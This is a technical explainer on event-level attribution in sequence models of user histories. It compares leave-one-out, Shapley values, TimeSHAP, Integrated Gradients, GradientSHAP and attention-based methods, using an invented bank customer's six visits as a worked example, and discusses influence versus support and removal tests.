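# Event-level attribution in sequence models: can a few influential interactions reproduce a full-history prediction?

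## User histories, sequence models and the question of influence

Banks, shops and video platforms keep a time-ordered record of what each user does, and they use sequence models to predict from that record what the user will do next. Event-level attribution methods explain a prediction by scoring each past event for its influence, meaning how much the event changes the model's output in that particular case. One can check the scores by keeping only the highest-scoring events and seeing whether the prediction stays the same or nearly the same, in which case those events are sufficient.

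Katariya, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *FinTRec*, tested at the US bank Capital One how well a model predicts from a short history. Their model predicts, among other things, which customers will take up a product such as a credit card. A version trained on only two visits per customer came within 2% of their best model on AUROC, a common measure of predictive quality. This result alone does not establish that the best model uses only two visits.

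### Events and histories

An event is one recorded interaction, and a history is a user's events in order of time. How much an event contains depends on the company. In the simplest recommenders, it is just an item number, such as film 318. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a banking model from the fintech company Revolut, defines an event as a timestamp plus a set of named fields, such as type, channel, direction or currency. Capital One groups its click records into sessions, which run from login until the customer logs out or has been idle for 30 minutes, so a single session can contain many clicks.

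Take an invented bank customer, Ana, with six visits:

| Visit | Date | What the bank recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Checks the balance on the phone |
| 2 | 9 March | Pays an electricity bill |
| 3 | 17 March | Opens the page that compares credit cards |
| 4 | 18 March | Opens the same page again |
| 5 | 27 March | Checks the balance |
| 6 | 2 April | Clicks a banner for the travel card |

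On the evening of 2 April, the bank's model receives these six events and outputs a probability that Ana will apply for a card within a month. She applies on 3 April. The application is the outcome being predicted, so the input must not include it.

Real histories are much longer. Revolut's training data contain 24 billion events from 26 million users, an average of over 900 each, and the most active users have tens of thousands. Models accept a fixed maximum number of events, so designers usually drop the oldest events from longer histories.

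### From events to a prediction

A neural network computes with numbers, so each event first has to become an embedding, a list of numbers, often a few hundred, whose values the network learns during training. For a catalogue of films, the embeddings form a lookup table with one row per film. Events with several fields need more preparation. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank splits a card transaction into small units called tokens. One token records whether money came in or went out, another places the amount in one of 21 size bands, three more give the month, day and weekday, and the rest are word fragments from the description. Each token has its own embedding. Revolut's model adds a stage that compresses all the tokens of an event into a single vector before the model combines the events.

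The next step mixes the events. Most current models are transformers, which do this by attention. For each event, the network computes a matching score with every event in the history, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and replaces the event's vector with the weighted average of all the vectors. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the embeddings, d is the length of the vectors in Q and K, and softmax turns the scores into weights. After one round, the vector for Ana's visit 6 contains some information from visits 3 and 4. Capital One's model runs ten such rounds in sequence.

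Attention on its own ignores order, so designers usually add information about position and clock time to the embeddings. They also choose whether each event can attend to later events as well as earlier ones. Capital One's click model lets each event attend only to earlier ones, while its model for product take-up lets each event attend to all the others.

Recurrent networks, an older design, process events one at a time and update a fixed-size vector, the hidden state, after each event. Whatever the network retains of visit 1 by visit 6 has to fit into that vector. State-space models such as Mamba are newer and also keep a running state. Their computation grows in proportion to the length of the history, whereas attention compares all pairs of events, so its computation grows with the square of the length. It is not settled which design suits user histories best. *How to model Human Actions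 distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) cites a comparison in which recurrent networks beat transformers at classifying event sequences.

The models also receive static context, which is input from outside the event sequence. Revolut's includes the customer's plan, region and balance band, plus the dates of a few milestones, such as the first top-up, because the cut-off would otherwise delete them. Capital One supplies the products a customer owns, the length of the relationship, and a 768-number embedding that summarises three years of transactions, payments and statements. Katariya and colleagues class this embedding as a dynamic signal because its contents change over time. For questions about event influence, though, it belongs with the static context, because shortening the list of visits does not remove it. If the embedding shows that Ana travels a lot, a model given only two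 of her visits still has that information.

The last layers combine the mixed events with the static context and produce the output. For a yes-or-no question, the output is one probability. For predicting the next item, it is one score per item in the catalogue, and sorting the scores gives a ranking.

Three measures of quality recur in this literature:

- AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case (a customer who applied) above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, and only the order of the scores matters.
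- Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what in fact happened. A p of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a p of 0.1 costs 2.30, so lower is better and confident mistakes are expensive.
- NDCG@10 applies to rankings and rewards putting the right item near the top of the first ten. With one right item at rank r it equals 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third, and by definition 0 for anything below tenth.

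Static context can affect how well a model predicts. When Katariya and colleagues removed the 768-number summary from their model, its log loss rose from 0.0439 to 0.0605.

### Four kinds of attribution

"Attribution" is an overworked word, and three other uses of it sit close enough to event-level attribution to cause trouble.

Feature attribution, in the narrow sense, scores the fields of the input, such as the amount, the device or the customer's age. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) lays out a history as a grid with one column per event and one row per field. Scoring the columns gives event-level attribution, and scoring the rows gives feature attribution. The method can also score single cells, such as the amount of the fourth payment. Its calculation is the same in each case except for which part of the grid the explainer replaces with average values. Many researchers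 use "feature" for any piece of input, and in that sense event-level attribution is feature attribution with a whole event as the unit.

Training-data attribution concerns other people's records. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines it as measuring how each training example shapes the model's behaviour. The most direct method deletes one example, retrains the model and compares the outputs. For Ana, it would identify the past customers whose histories led the model to associate the comparison page with applications. It gets confused with sufficiency tests because some of them also train a new model. Those tests keep all the customers but shorten each one's history, whereas training-data attribution removes whole examples.

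Marketing attribution divides the credit for a sale among the advertisements and other touchpoints that preceded it. The crudest rule, last-touch, would give the banner in visit 6 all the credit for Ana's application. Multi-touch rules spread the credit over the whole path. Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution*, argue that credit should be proportional to incremental effect, meaning the sales that would not have happened without the advertisement. In their example, a brand campaign brings in an extra $2,000 and a product campaign an extra $6,000, so the product campaign should get three times as much credit. Measuring the extra sales takes an experiment that withholds the advertisement from a random group. Models fitted to ordinary records are a poor substitute. Lewis and colleagues cite a study of almost 2,000 campaigns at Meta in which such models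 misjudged the effects of advertising by 488% to 948%.

In practice, the boundary between marketing attribution and event-level attribution is blurry. *LiDDA* (Bencina, Aykutlug and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn system that trains a transformer to predict conversions, then treats the attention weights, scaled to add up to 1, as each touchpoint's percentage contribution to the sale. The system computes event-level attribution but labels the result marketing attribution. The LinkedIn team is aware of this gap and calibrates the shares against a separate model of overall channel effects. Without some outside calibration of this kind, attention weights describe a prediction model and don't establish what effect the advertisements had.

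### Three questions about an event

A person might ask three different questions about visit 4: does the model use it, does it carry information about whether Ana will apply, and did it cause her to apply?

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make distinctions of this kind exact by defining what it would take for an input to be irrelevant. Their definitions are for inputs in general, and they carry over to events:

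- The model does not use event j if its output never depends on j, so that f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every history x, where x₋ⱼ is the history without event j. A local version asks only for histories close to the one at hand.
- Event j carries no further information if, given all the other events, it says nothing more about the outcome Y: the conditional mutual information I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ) is zero. A separate condition, I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0, means that j is uninformative even when considered alone.
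- Event j has no causal effect if P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every x. The "do" stands for stepping in and setting the event by force, as an experiment would.

The first definition of influence concerns only the model, and the second only the data. Even unlimited ordinary data may not be enough to establish influence under the third. The second definition can mean either that an event is informative on its own or that it adds information once other events are known. For example, Ana's visits 3 and 4, both to the comparison page, are each informative on their own, but neither adds much once the other is known.

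Different ways of computing influence can give different answers for the same model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. One standard method gave body mass index no credit, which correctly describes the model. Another gave it credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses. Chen and colleagues treat both answers as legitimate and say the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. With *ExplainerPFN* (2026), only the second option is available, because it estimates influence from the data and predictions alone, without access to the model.

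Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues illustrate the gap between prediction and cause in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which simulates a software company's customers. In their model, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. This works as a prediction because people who need the product use it heavily, run into more bugs and report them. But in the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. Ana's banner click could be a similar case. If she had made up her mind on 18 March, the click is an excellent predictor of the application but did nothing to cause it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that most attribution methods compute associations, and that a causal reading needs assumptions that studies rarely state.

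### Why people ask

The relevant question depends on the person's purpose, and people who debug a model want to know what it uses. Bento and colleagues examined a model that detects when fraudsters take over bank accounts. Its influence scores matched a pattern that fraud analysts recognise: an enrolment followed by a login and a transaction. The scores also showed that the client's age had a suspiciously strong influence, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients.

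Engineers who want to reduce computation and storage need a short history that keeps enough information to predict well. Whether the original model relied on the same events is secondary. Attention compares all pairs of events, so shortening a history from 1,000 events to 100 reduces that part of the computation to a hundredth. *Explainability-Guided History Distillation for Efficient Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses influence scores to choose which events to keep in storage.

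When a company explains a decision to a customer or a regulator, it matters which inputs the model used. Katariya and colleagues mention US fair-lending law and the European "right to explanation" as reasons for wanting visit-level scores. In a loan experiment, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by influence and set the top ones to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking was true to the model than when it was true to the data, so an applicant who followed the second ranking would have worked on changing features that the lender's model hardly used.

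Katariya and colleagues also list budget attribution among the uses of visit-level scores, and that is a causal question. The bank could not tell from a high score for visit 6 whether to pay for more banners. To find out, it would have to hide the banner from a random group of customers and count the applications.

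## Scoring the influence of each event

Call Ana's two visits to the comparison page events A and B, call her click on the travel-card banner event C, and leave the other visits aside. Suppose the bank's model gives these scores, measured from the level it outputs when it receives none of the three:

| Events the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
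| A and C | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 |

Event A or B alone scores 0.6, the two together also score 0.6, and adding C always raises the score by 0.2. If v(S) is the score on a set of events S, then v(A, C) is 0.8. An attribution method reduces the scores for all eight subsets of these events to three numbers, one per event, and there is more than one defensible way to do this.

In a real model, the starting level reflects the static context, such as the 768-number summary in the model by Katariya and colleagues, so the event scores divide up only what the visits add to that level.

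### Leave-one-out

The simplest method scores the complete history, takes out one event, scores the history again and records the difference:

φⱼ = f(x) − f(x₋ⱼ)

A positive φⱼ means event j supports the outcome, because removing the event lowers the score. Scoring a history of n events takes n + 1 model runs. The runs are independent, so engineers can do them all in one batch.

Removing A leaves B and C, which still score 0.8, so A gets 0. B gets 0 for the same reason. Removing C lowers the score to 0.6, so C gets 0.2.

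These numbers correctly describe what would change if one event were missing and the rest stayed, but they explain the 0.8 poorly. They add up to only 0.2 and give no credit to the two events behind most of the score. Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If a model gave 0.6 when it received both A and B, and 0 otherwise, each event would be credited with the full 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The results also depend on whether the analyst replaces the missing event with an average event, a blank or nothing at all.

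### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the events are the players and the score is the payoff. Line the events up in some order, add them to an empty history one at a time, and record how much the score rises as each one arrives. An event's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. With three events there are six:

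| Order of arrival | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.2** |

An event's rise depends only on which events came before it, whatever their order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore write the same average as a sum over sets:

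φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of events that excludes j, and |S| is the number of events in S. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which the events in S, and no others, come before j. For A, this factor is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {B}, 1/6 for {C} and 1/3 for {B, C}. A raises the score by 0.6 when B is absent and doesn't change it when B is present, which gives 0.6/3 + 0.6/6 = 0.3.

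Lundberg and Lee argue for this rule by considering explanations that approximate the model as a starting level plus a score φⱼ for each event present. They prove that, among these explanations, only Shapley values meet three conditions: this sum equals the model's output, an absent event gets a score of zero, and an event's score does not fall if the model changes so that the event contributes at least as much as before in every context. Leave-one-out fails the first condition.

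Leave-one-out ranks C first and ties A and B for last, while Shapley values reverse that order. If an analyst can keep only two events, the top two by Shapley value, A and B, give a score of 0.6, while A and C give the full 0.8. The events with the highest individual scores therefore may not form the best subset.

This happens because the additive form predicts 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for A and C, while the model gives 0.8. Lundberg and Lee's conditions guarantee a match only for the complete history and the empty one. Leave-one-out picks a best pair here, C plus either of the tied events, but only by luck. With a fourth event, D, that always contributes 0.05, the method's top two become C and D, for which the model gives 0.25. Finding sets of events that work well jointly is a separate problem from scoring events one by one.

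Exact Shapley values need a run of the model for every subset, which is 8 runs for three events, 64 for Ana's six visits and more than a billion for a history of 30. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits the additive formula to the results by weighted linear regression. Each subset gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

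where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights, a regression on all the subsets returns the Shapley values exactly. The very small and very large subsets dominate. In a 30-event history, a subset of one event weighs about 40 million times as much as any particular subset of 15. In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee found that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over a sample of orders when the model was nonlinear.

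### TimeSHAP

KernelSHAP does not suit recurrent networks as it stands. It alters only the latest input and leaves the hidden state alone, so the latest event gets all the credit. Bento and colleagues built TimeSHAP to alter the whole history instead. For event-level scores they use

h(z) = X·D_z + B·(I − D_z)

X is the history, with one column per event. The list z marks each event to keep with a 1 and each event to remove with a 0. D_z is the diagonal matrix with z on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix, and B holds the average value of each field in the training data. Events marked 1 keep their values, and events marked 0 get the averages. The network then processes the altered history from the start, so its hidden state changes too, and the regression proceeds as in KernelSHAP.

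The difficulty is length. The median history in their fraud data had 138.5 events, which means around 2¹³⁹ subsets, and the team's budget was 32,000 samples. They reduced the number of events to score by merging old ones. Their algorithm works back from the most recent event. At each point it splits the history into an old block and a recent block and computes the old block's exact Shapley value, for which four runs are enough:

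w_old = ½ [v(old) − v(none)] + ½ [v(all) − v(recent)]

TimeSHAP stops the search at the first split where the absolute value of w_old is below a chosen threshold, then treats the whole old block as a single event. The number of runs for this search grows only linearly with the length of the history. With a threshold of 0.025, the median number of units to score fell from 138.5 to 14, and the share of histories short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58.3%.

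Pruning can merge old events that the model does use, because the two halves of w_old can cancel. If the old events raise the score by 0.2 on their own and lower it by 0.2 when the recent ones are present, w_old is 0 and the algorithm merges them. Sampling noise also makes the scores vary considerably between runs. When Bento and colleagues ran TimeSHAP ten times, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.71 times their mean without pruning and 0.98 times with it. One run is therefore not enough for an analyst who cares about the exact ranking of events by influence.

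Bento and colleagues used TimeSHAP to explain the first alert in each history that had one, as scored by their account-takeover model, a recurrent network that scores transactions. On average, the current transaction accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. The event just before the transaction contributed an average of only 0.06, compared with 0.28 for the transaction itself, because that event was usually a login.

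Individual alerts can differ greatly from the average. In one history of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the current transaction contributed 0.001. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the transaction just before the current one contributed 0.24. The earlier events were already enough evidence of a takeover for the model.

The current transaction's 41% Shapley share does not measure how much of the score the model would produce from that transaction alone. In the A-B-C example, A's share is 0.3 out of 0.8, or 37.5%, but A alone produces 0.6, which is 75% of the full score. Finding the corresponding figure for the fraud model would require a keep-only test.

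### Integrated Gradients

Removing events takes many runs of the model, whereas computing a gradient takes only one backward pass through the network. The gradient shows how fast the output would change with each input number, but it describes only very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input is the only reason the output is 1.

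The A-B-C model has the same flat stretch. Let a, b and c run from 0 (event absent) to 1 (event present) and write the model as

f(a, b, c) = 0.6 · min(1, a + b) + 0.2c

This formula reproduces all eight scores. With all three events present, a + b equals 2 and the first term is flat, so the gradients are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C, the same as the leave-one-out scores.

Integrated Gradients avoids the flat stretch by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for an empty input, to the real input x:

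IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, a, b and c all equal α along the line. The sum a + b reaches 1 at the halfway point, so the gradient for A is 0.6 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. A's score is the average, 0.3, and B's score is the same. The gradient for C is 0.2 throughout, so C's score is 0.2. The scores match the Shapley values and add up to f(x) − f(x′) = 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to this difference, a property they call completeness.

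A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and completeness can be used to check whether there are enough of them. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only two lie on the first half of the line, so A and B get 0.24 each. The total is 0.68 instead of 0.8, so five points are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The number of points does not grow with the number of events, so the method suits long histories.

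An event number or a merchant category cannot vary smoothly, so analysts compute gradients with respect to the embeddings instead. An event with a 128-number embedding gets 128 scores, which the analyst can group in different ways. Palagin (2026), in *User-Centric Modeling of Transactional Sequences with Explainable State Space Models*, grouped them by field across whole histories. On shopping data from Taobao, the item's identity scored 0.524 and the type of action 0.476. Adding up the scores within each event gives event-level attribution from the same gradients.

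Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Along the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the inputs, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so only x₁ affects the output and it gets all the credit. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

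They object that Shapley calculations run the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may look nothing like its training data. The same objection applies to their own method, since a point halfway along the line consists of half-strength events that no customer ever produced. Their method's result also depends on the baseline, and computing it requires access to the network's internals, whereas TimeSHAP needs only the model's outputs.

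### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP replaces the single baseline with a set of references and the evenly spaced points with random ones. Each step draws a reference x′ from the set and a random α between 0 and 1, computes the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiplies it by x − x′. The score is the average over many such draws:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

If the references are real histories from the training data, the scores explain how this customer differs from typical ones. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten methods at Capital One, used 20 draws, four all-zero references and no added noise. With only zeros as references, GradientSHAP estimates the same quantity as Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. So despite its name, it does not generally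 return Shapley values, and for min(x₁, x₂) it would give x₁ all the credit when x₁ is smaller.

Random draws add noise to the scores. In the A-B-C model, each draw gives A a score of 0.6 if α is below one half and 0 otherwise. Over 20 draws, A's score averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, while C's is always 0.2. In roughly one run in 17, α is below one half in six or fewer draws, and C scores higher than A and B. Pandey and colleagues fixed the random seed before each calculation, which makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

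### Attention tracing

A transformer already computes attention weights, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2020) use this approach for card fraud in *Modeling Users' Behavior Sequences with Hierarchical Explainable Network for Cross-domain Fraud Detection*. Their network weights each past event, sums the weighted events, joins the result to the vector of the payment in question and predicts from both. They treat the weights as the events' importance. However, the weights always add up to 1, so they don't show whether the prediction depended mainly on the history or on the payment's own details.

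With several layers of attention, the weights in the top layer refer to vectors that are already mixtures. Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, trace the weights back down. They place a fixed quantity of attention at the output and pass it down layer by layer:

Aᵢ(layer l) = Σⱼ αᵢ→ⱼ · Aⱼ(layer l + 1)

Here αᵢ→ⱼ is the weight that position j gives to position i. Transformers run several sets of weights, called heads, in parallel, and the last step adds up what each event receives across the heads.

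This example traces Ana's events through a model with one head and two layers, where the output depends on the last position, C. In the upper layer, C puts a weight of 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on itself. In the lower layer, A's vector comes entirely from A, B's comes half from A and half from B, and C's comes 0.4 from A, 0.4 from B and 0.2 from itself. The trace for A is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.49. The traces for B and C are 0.39 and 0.12.

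That calculation did not use the eight scores, so any model with these attention weights would produce the same trace, whatever it predicted. Wu and colleagues deliberately leave out the feed-forward layers, which transform each vector after attention, and the residual connections, which carry vectors past the attention step unchanged. They also follow each head straight down, although the layers in between mix the heads. Their evidence is that words with high traced attention tended to be ones people had labelled as emotional. This is what one would expect from a sentiment model, but it does not test whether the model's output depended on those words.

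Another problem, according to an analysis cited by Wu and colleagues, is that attention weights are not uniquely determined once a sequence has more items than each head's vectors have numbers. Different weights can then yield the same output. User histories easily pass that limit. The standard transformer in the benchmark by Pandey and colleagues has 32 numbers per head, and their main tests use histories of 100 to 1,000 events.

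### Grad-SAM

Grad-SAM brings the output back in by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, define the score of input i as

rᵢ = (1 / LMN) · Σ_l Σ_m Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · max(0, Gᵢⱼ)

for L layers, M heads and N inputs. Aᵢⱼ is the attention that i receives from j in a given layer and head, and Gᵢⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. An input scores highly if it receives a lot of attention and if still more attention would raise the output. The cost is one forward and one backward pass.

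The max(0, ·) sets every negative gradient to zero so that many small negative terms don't mask the few large positive ones. Barkan and colleagues saw this masking in a language model with 144 heads, where a great many attention weights were close to zero but had negative gradients. To check the effect of zeroing, they kept only the 20% of words that scored highest in news articles and had the model classify what was left. The model reached an F1 (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.921, against 0.942 on the full text. When they left the negative gradients in, F1 was 0.778, which was worse than the 0.855 from attention weights alone.

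Grad-SAM sets negative gradients to zero, so it can never show that an event lowered the score. It also uses the gradient at the real input, which can be zero where the score has leveled off, a problem Integrated Gradients was designed to avoid. If the model already has all the information it can use from the comparison page, more attention to A or B doesn't raise the score, and both get an influence of 0.

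### How much the rankings differ

The table below compares the methods on the three-event example. The attention row uses the invented weights, and the Grad-SAM row assumes a model that has reached the flat stretch.

| Method | A, B, C | Cost for n events | Negative scores possible? | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0.2 | n + 1 runs | Yes | No fixed total |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 2ⁿ runs | Yes | Full score minus empty score |
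| TimeSHAP | Estimates of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | Up to 32,000 runs in the fraud study, plus pruning | Yes | Full score minus empty score |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Yes | Full score minus baseline score, approximately |
| GradientSHAP | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 on average | 20 gradients in the Capital One benchmark | Yes | Full score minus average reference score, on average |
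| Attention tracing | 0.49, 0.39, 0.12 | One run | No | The attention placed at the output |
| Grad-SAM | 0, 0, above 0 | One run and one gradient | No | No fixed total |

Real models produce such disagreements too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks that measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey attribute much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as an absent event and which path leads from the baseline to the input, and conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. A disagreement therefore does not prove that one of the methods is broken, since leave-one-out and Shapley values reverse each other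 on the A-B-C model even though both calculations are correct.

### Influence and support

An event's influence is the size of its effect on the prediction, and its support is the direction of that effect. An event with a large influence can point away from the right answer. *When History Misleads* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Meta and Duke University, examines this problem in recommenders that read a written request along with the user's history. In its illustration, a user who once watched a video about braised pork ribs asks for a quick vegetarian dinner. The video raises a three-hour beef stew in the ranking and lowers the chickpea pasta that the user wants. It has a large influence on the ranking, and its support for the pasta is negative.

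The audit covered 1,600 requests with 47,972 past events, about 30 per request, and two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, both fine-tuned to recommend items. Yin and colleagues replaced one event at a time with a placeholder and ran the frozen model again, which is leave-one-out. They took two measurements from each run:

- Influence was the distance between the model's predictions with and without the event. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and positive otherwise. Computing it does not require knowing what the user went on to choose.
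- Support was the log-probability of the item the user did choose, with the event present, minus the same quantity with the event masked.

The Spearman correlation between an event's influence and the size of its support was 0.300 for Llama and 0.167 for Gemma. With signed support, the correlations were 0.045 and 0.002. Picking the most influential event in a history instead of a random one raised the chance of finding a supportive event by 0.24 percentage points for Llama and 0.42 for Gemma, and both confidence intervals included zero.

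The models represent each item as a sequence of three codes. Yin and colleagues measured influence on the predictions for the first code only, but support on all three codes of one particular item, which may help explain why influence correlates only modestly even with the size of support. This mismatch cannot explain why influence does so much worse on direction, since both comparisons use the same influence scores.

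A signed score for the model's own top recommendation does not solve the problem either, because that recommendation was wrong for 1,488 of the 1,600 requests with Llama and 1,424 with Gemma. In those cases, support for the recommended item correlated slightly negatively with support for the item the user wanted (−0.055 for Llama and −0.050 for Gemma). The attribution can still be correct, since explaining why a model recommended the beef stew means identifying the events that supported that recommendation. It is misleading only if someone reads those events as good evidence about the user.

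An event's support also depends on the request and the item being scored. Yin and colleagues found that replacing the request with a generic one changed the sign of an event's support more often than rewording it did, by 17.10 percentage points for Llama and 4.65 for Gemma. An item's rank depends on its competitors as well. For requests where the right item had missed the top ten, the researchers deleted the event that held that item back the most. In 11.8% of cases with Llama and 16.7% with Gemma, the deletion helped a competitor near the cut-off more than it helped the right item. It brought the right item into the top ten in only 1.08% and 1.50% of cases, respectively. Explaining an item's rank therefore requires scoring each event by its effect on the gap between that item and its competitors.

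### What unsigned scores lose

Gradient methods produce one signed number for each entry in an event's embedding, but ranking events requires one number per event. Summing these numbers keeps a sign, but Pandey and colleagues take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, which is never negative. They define a positive score as marking an event that raises the predicted probability and a negative score as marking one that lowers it. The norm removes that distinction from their Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP scores, which then measure something closer to influence.

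Scoring an event by the norm of its contributions, rather than their sum, hides whether the event raises or lowers the score and can also change the order of the events. Suppose that each embedding has two entries, and that A's contributions are 0.2 and 0.1 while C's are 0.5 and −0.3. A ranks above C by sum (0.3 against 0.2) but below it by norm (0.22 against 0.58), because C's contributions largely cancel in the sum but not in the norm. An event with contributions of −0.2 and −0.1 has the same norm as A, although it lowers the score by 0.3. Norms also don't add up to the model's output, so the completeness check on the number of points works only if the analyst applies it before taking the norm.

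To compare events by the size of their influence, regardless of direction, an analyst can sum each event's entries and then take the absolute value of the sum. Positive and negative entries within an event still offset each other, and the signed sum remains available.

The choice of which of the two to rank by depends on the purpose. Suppose Ana's history contains one more event, E, perhaps a visit to the page for closing an account, that always lowers the score by 0.3, so the full score is now 0.5. Someone who wants to know which events count in favor of an application should rank by support, which puts E last. Someone who wants a short history that reproduces the prediction has to include E, because A and C alone give 0.8, well above the full score, while A, C and E give exactly 0.5.

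## Removing events to check a ranking

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and attention tracing can rank the same three events in different orders. An analyst can use a removal test to find out which order best matches what a model relies on. The analyst removes the events that a method ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how far the prediction falls. If the ranking is a good guide to the model, removing those events should lower the prediction more than removing the same number at random.

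Sarpong and Commey note that researchers measure faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One is the completeness check, which Integrated Gradients passes however it distributes credit among the events, so the check can't reveal a wrong ranking. A removal test could in principle reveal one, but its result depends heavily on what the analyst substitutes for the removed event.

### What removal does to the rest of the history

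Suppose the bank wants to remove visit 4, Ana's second look at the comparison page on 18 March. It has three main options:

| Option | Length | Positions of the other visits | Time gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the visit and close the gap | Six visits become five | Some move by one place | The nine days before visit 5 become ten |
| Put in a blank, such as a zero vector, padding or a mask token | Same | Same | Same, if the blank keeps the date |
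| Put in another event from the data | Same | Same | Same, if the new event takes over the date |

The padding determines which visits change position after a deletion. SASRec, the recommender that Kang and McAuley introduced in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (2018), pads short histories on the left and adds a learned position vector to every item. Deleting visit 4 therefore leaves visits 5 and 6 in place but moves visits 1 to 3 one position closer to the end, which unintentionally changes their position vectors.

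Recommenders usually cut a long history to a fixed length, as *BiCoRec* (2025) describes. If the engineer deletes an event before this cut is made, an older event that would have been dropped is kept. The test then measures the effect of replacing the deleted event with the older one rather than simply removing it.

Removing a visit also complicates the time gaps. Suppose each visit records the number of days since the previous one, and visit 5 records nine. Keeping the nine after removing visit 4 reveals that something happened on 18 March, but recalculating it changes a visit that was supposed to stay the same. *Enhancing Temporal Sensitivity of Large Language Model for Recommendation with Counterfactual Tuning* (2025) isolates the effect of timing by giving every item the time embedding of the first one, so that all of them appear to happen at once, and comparing the predictions. A similar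 run would help to separate the effect of losing visit 4 from the effect of a longer gap.

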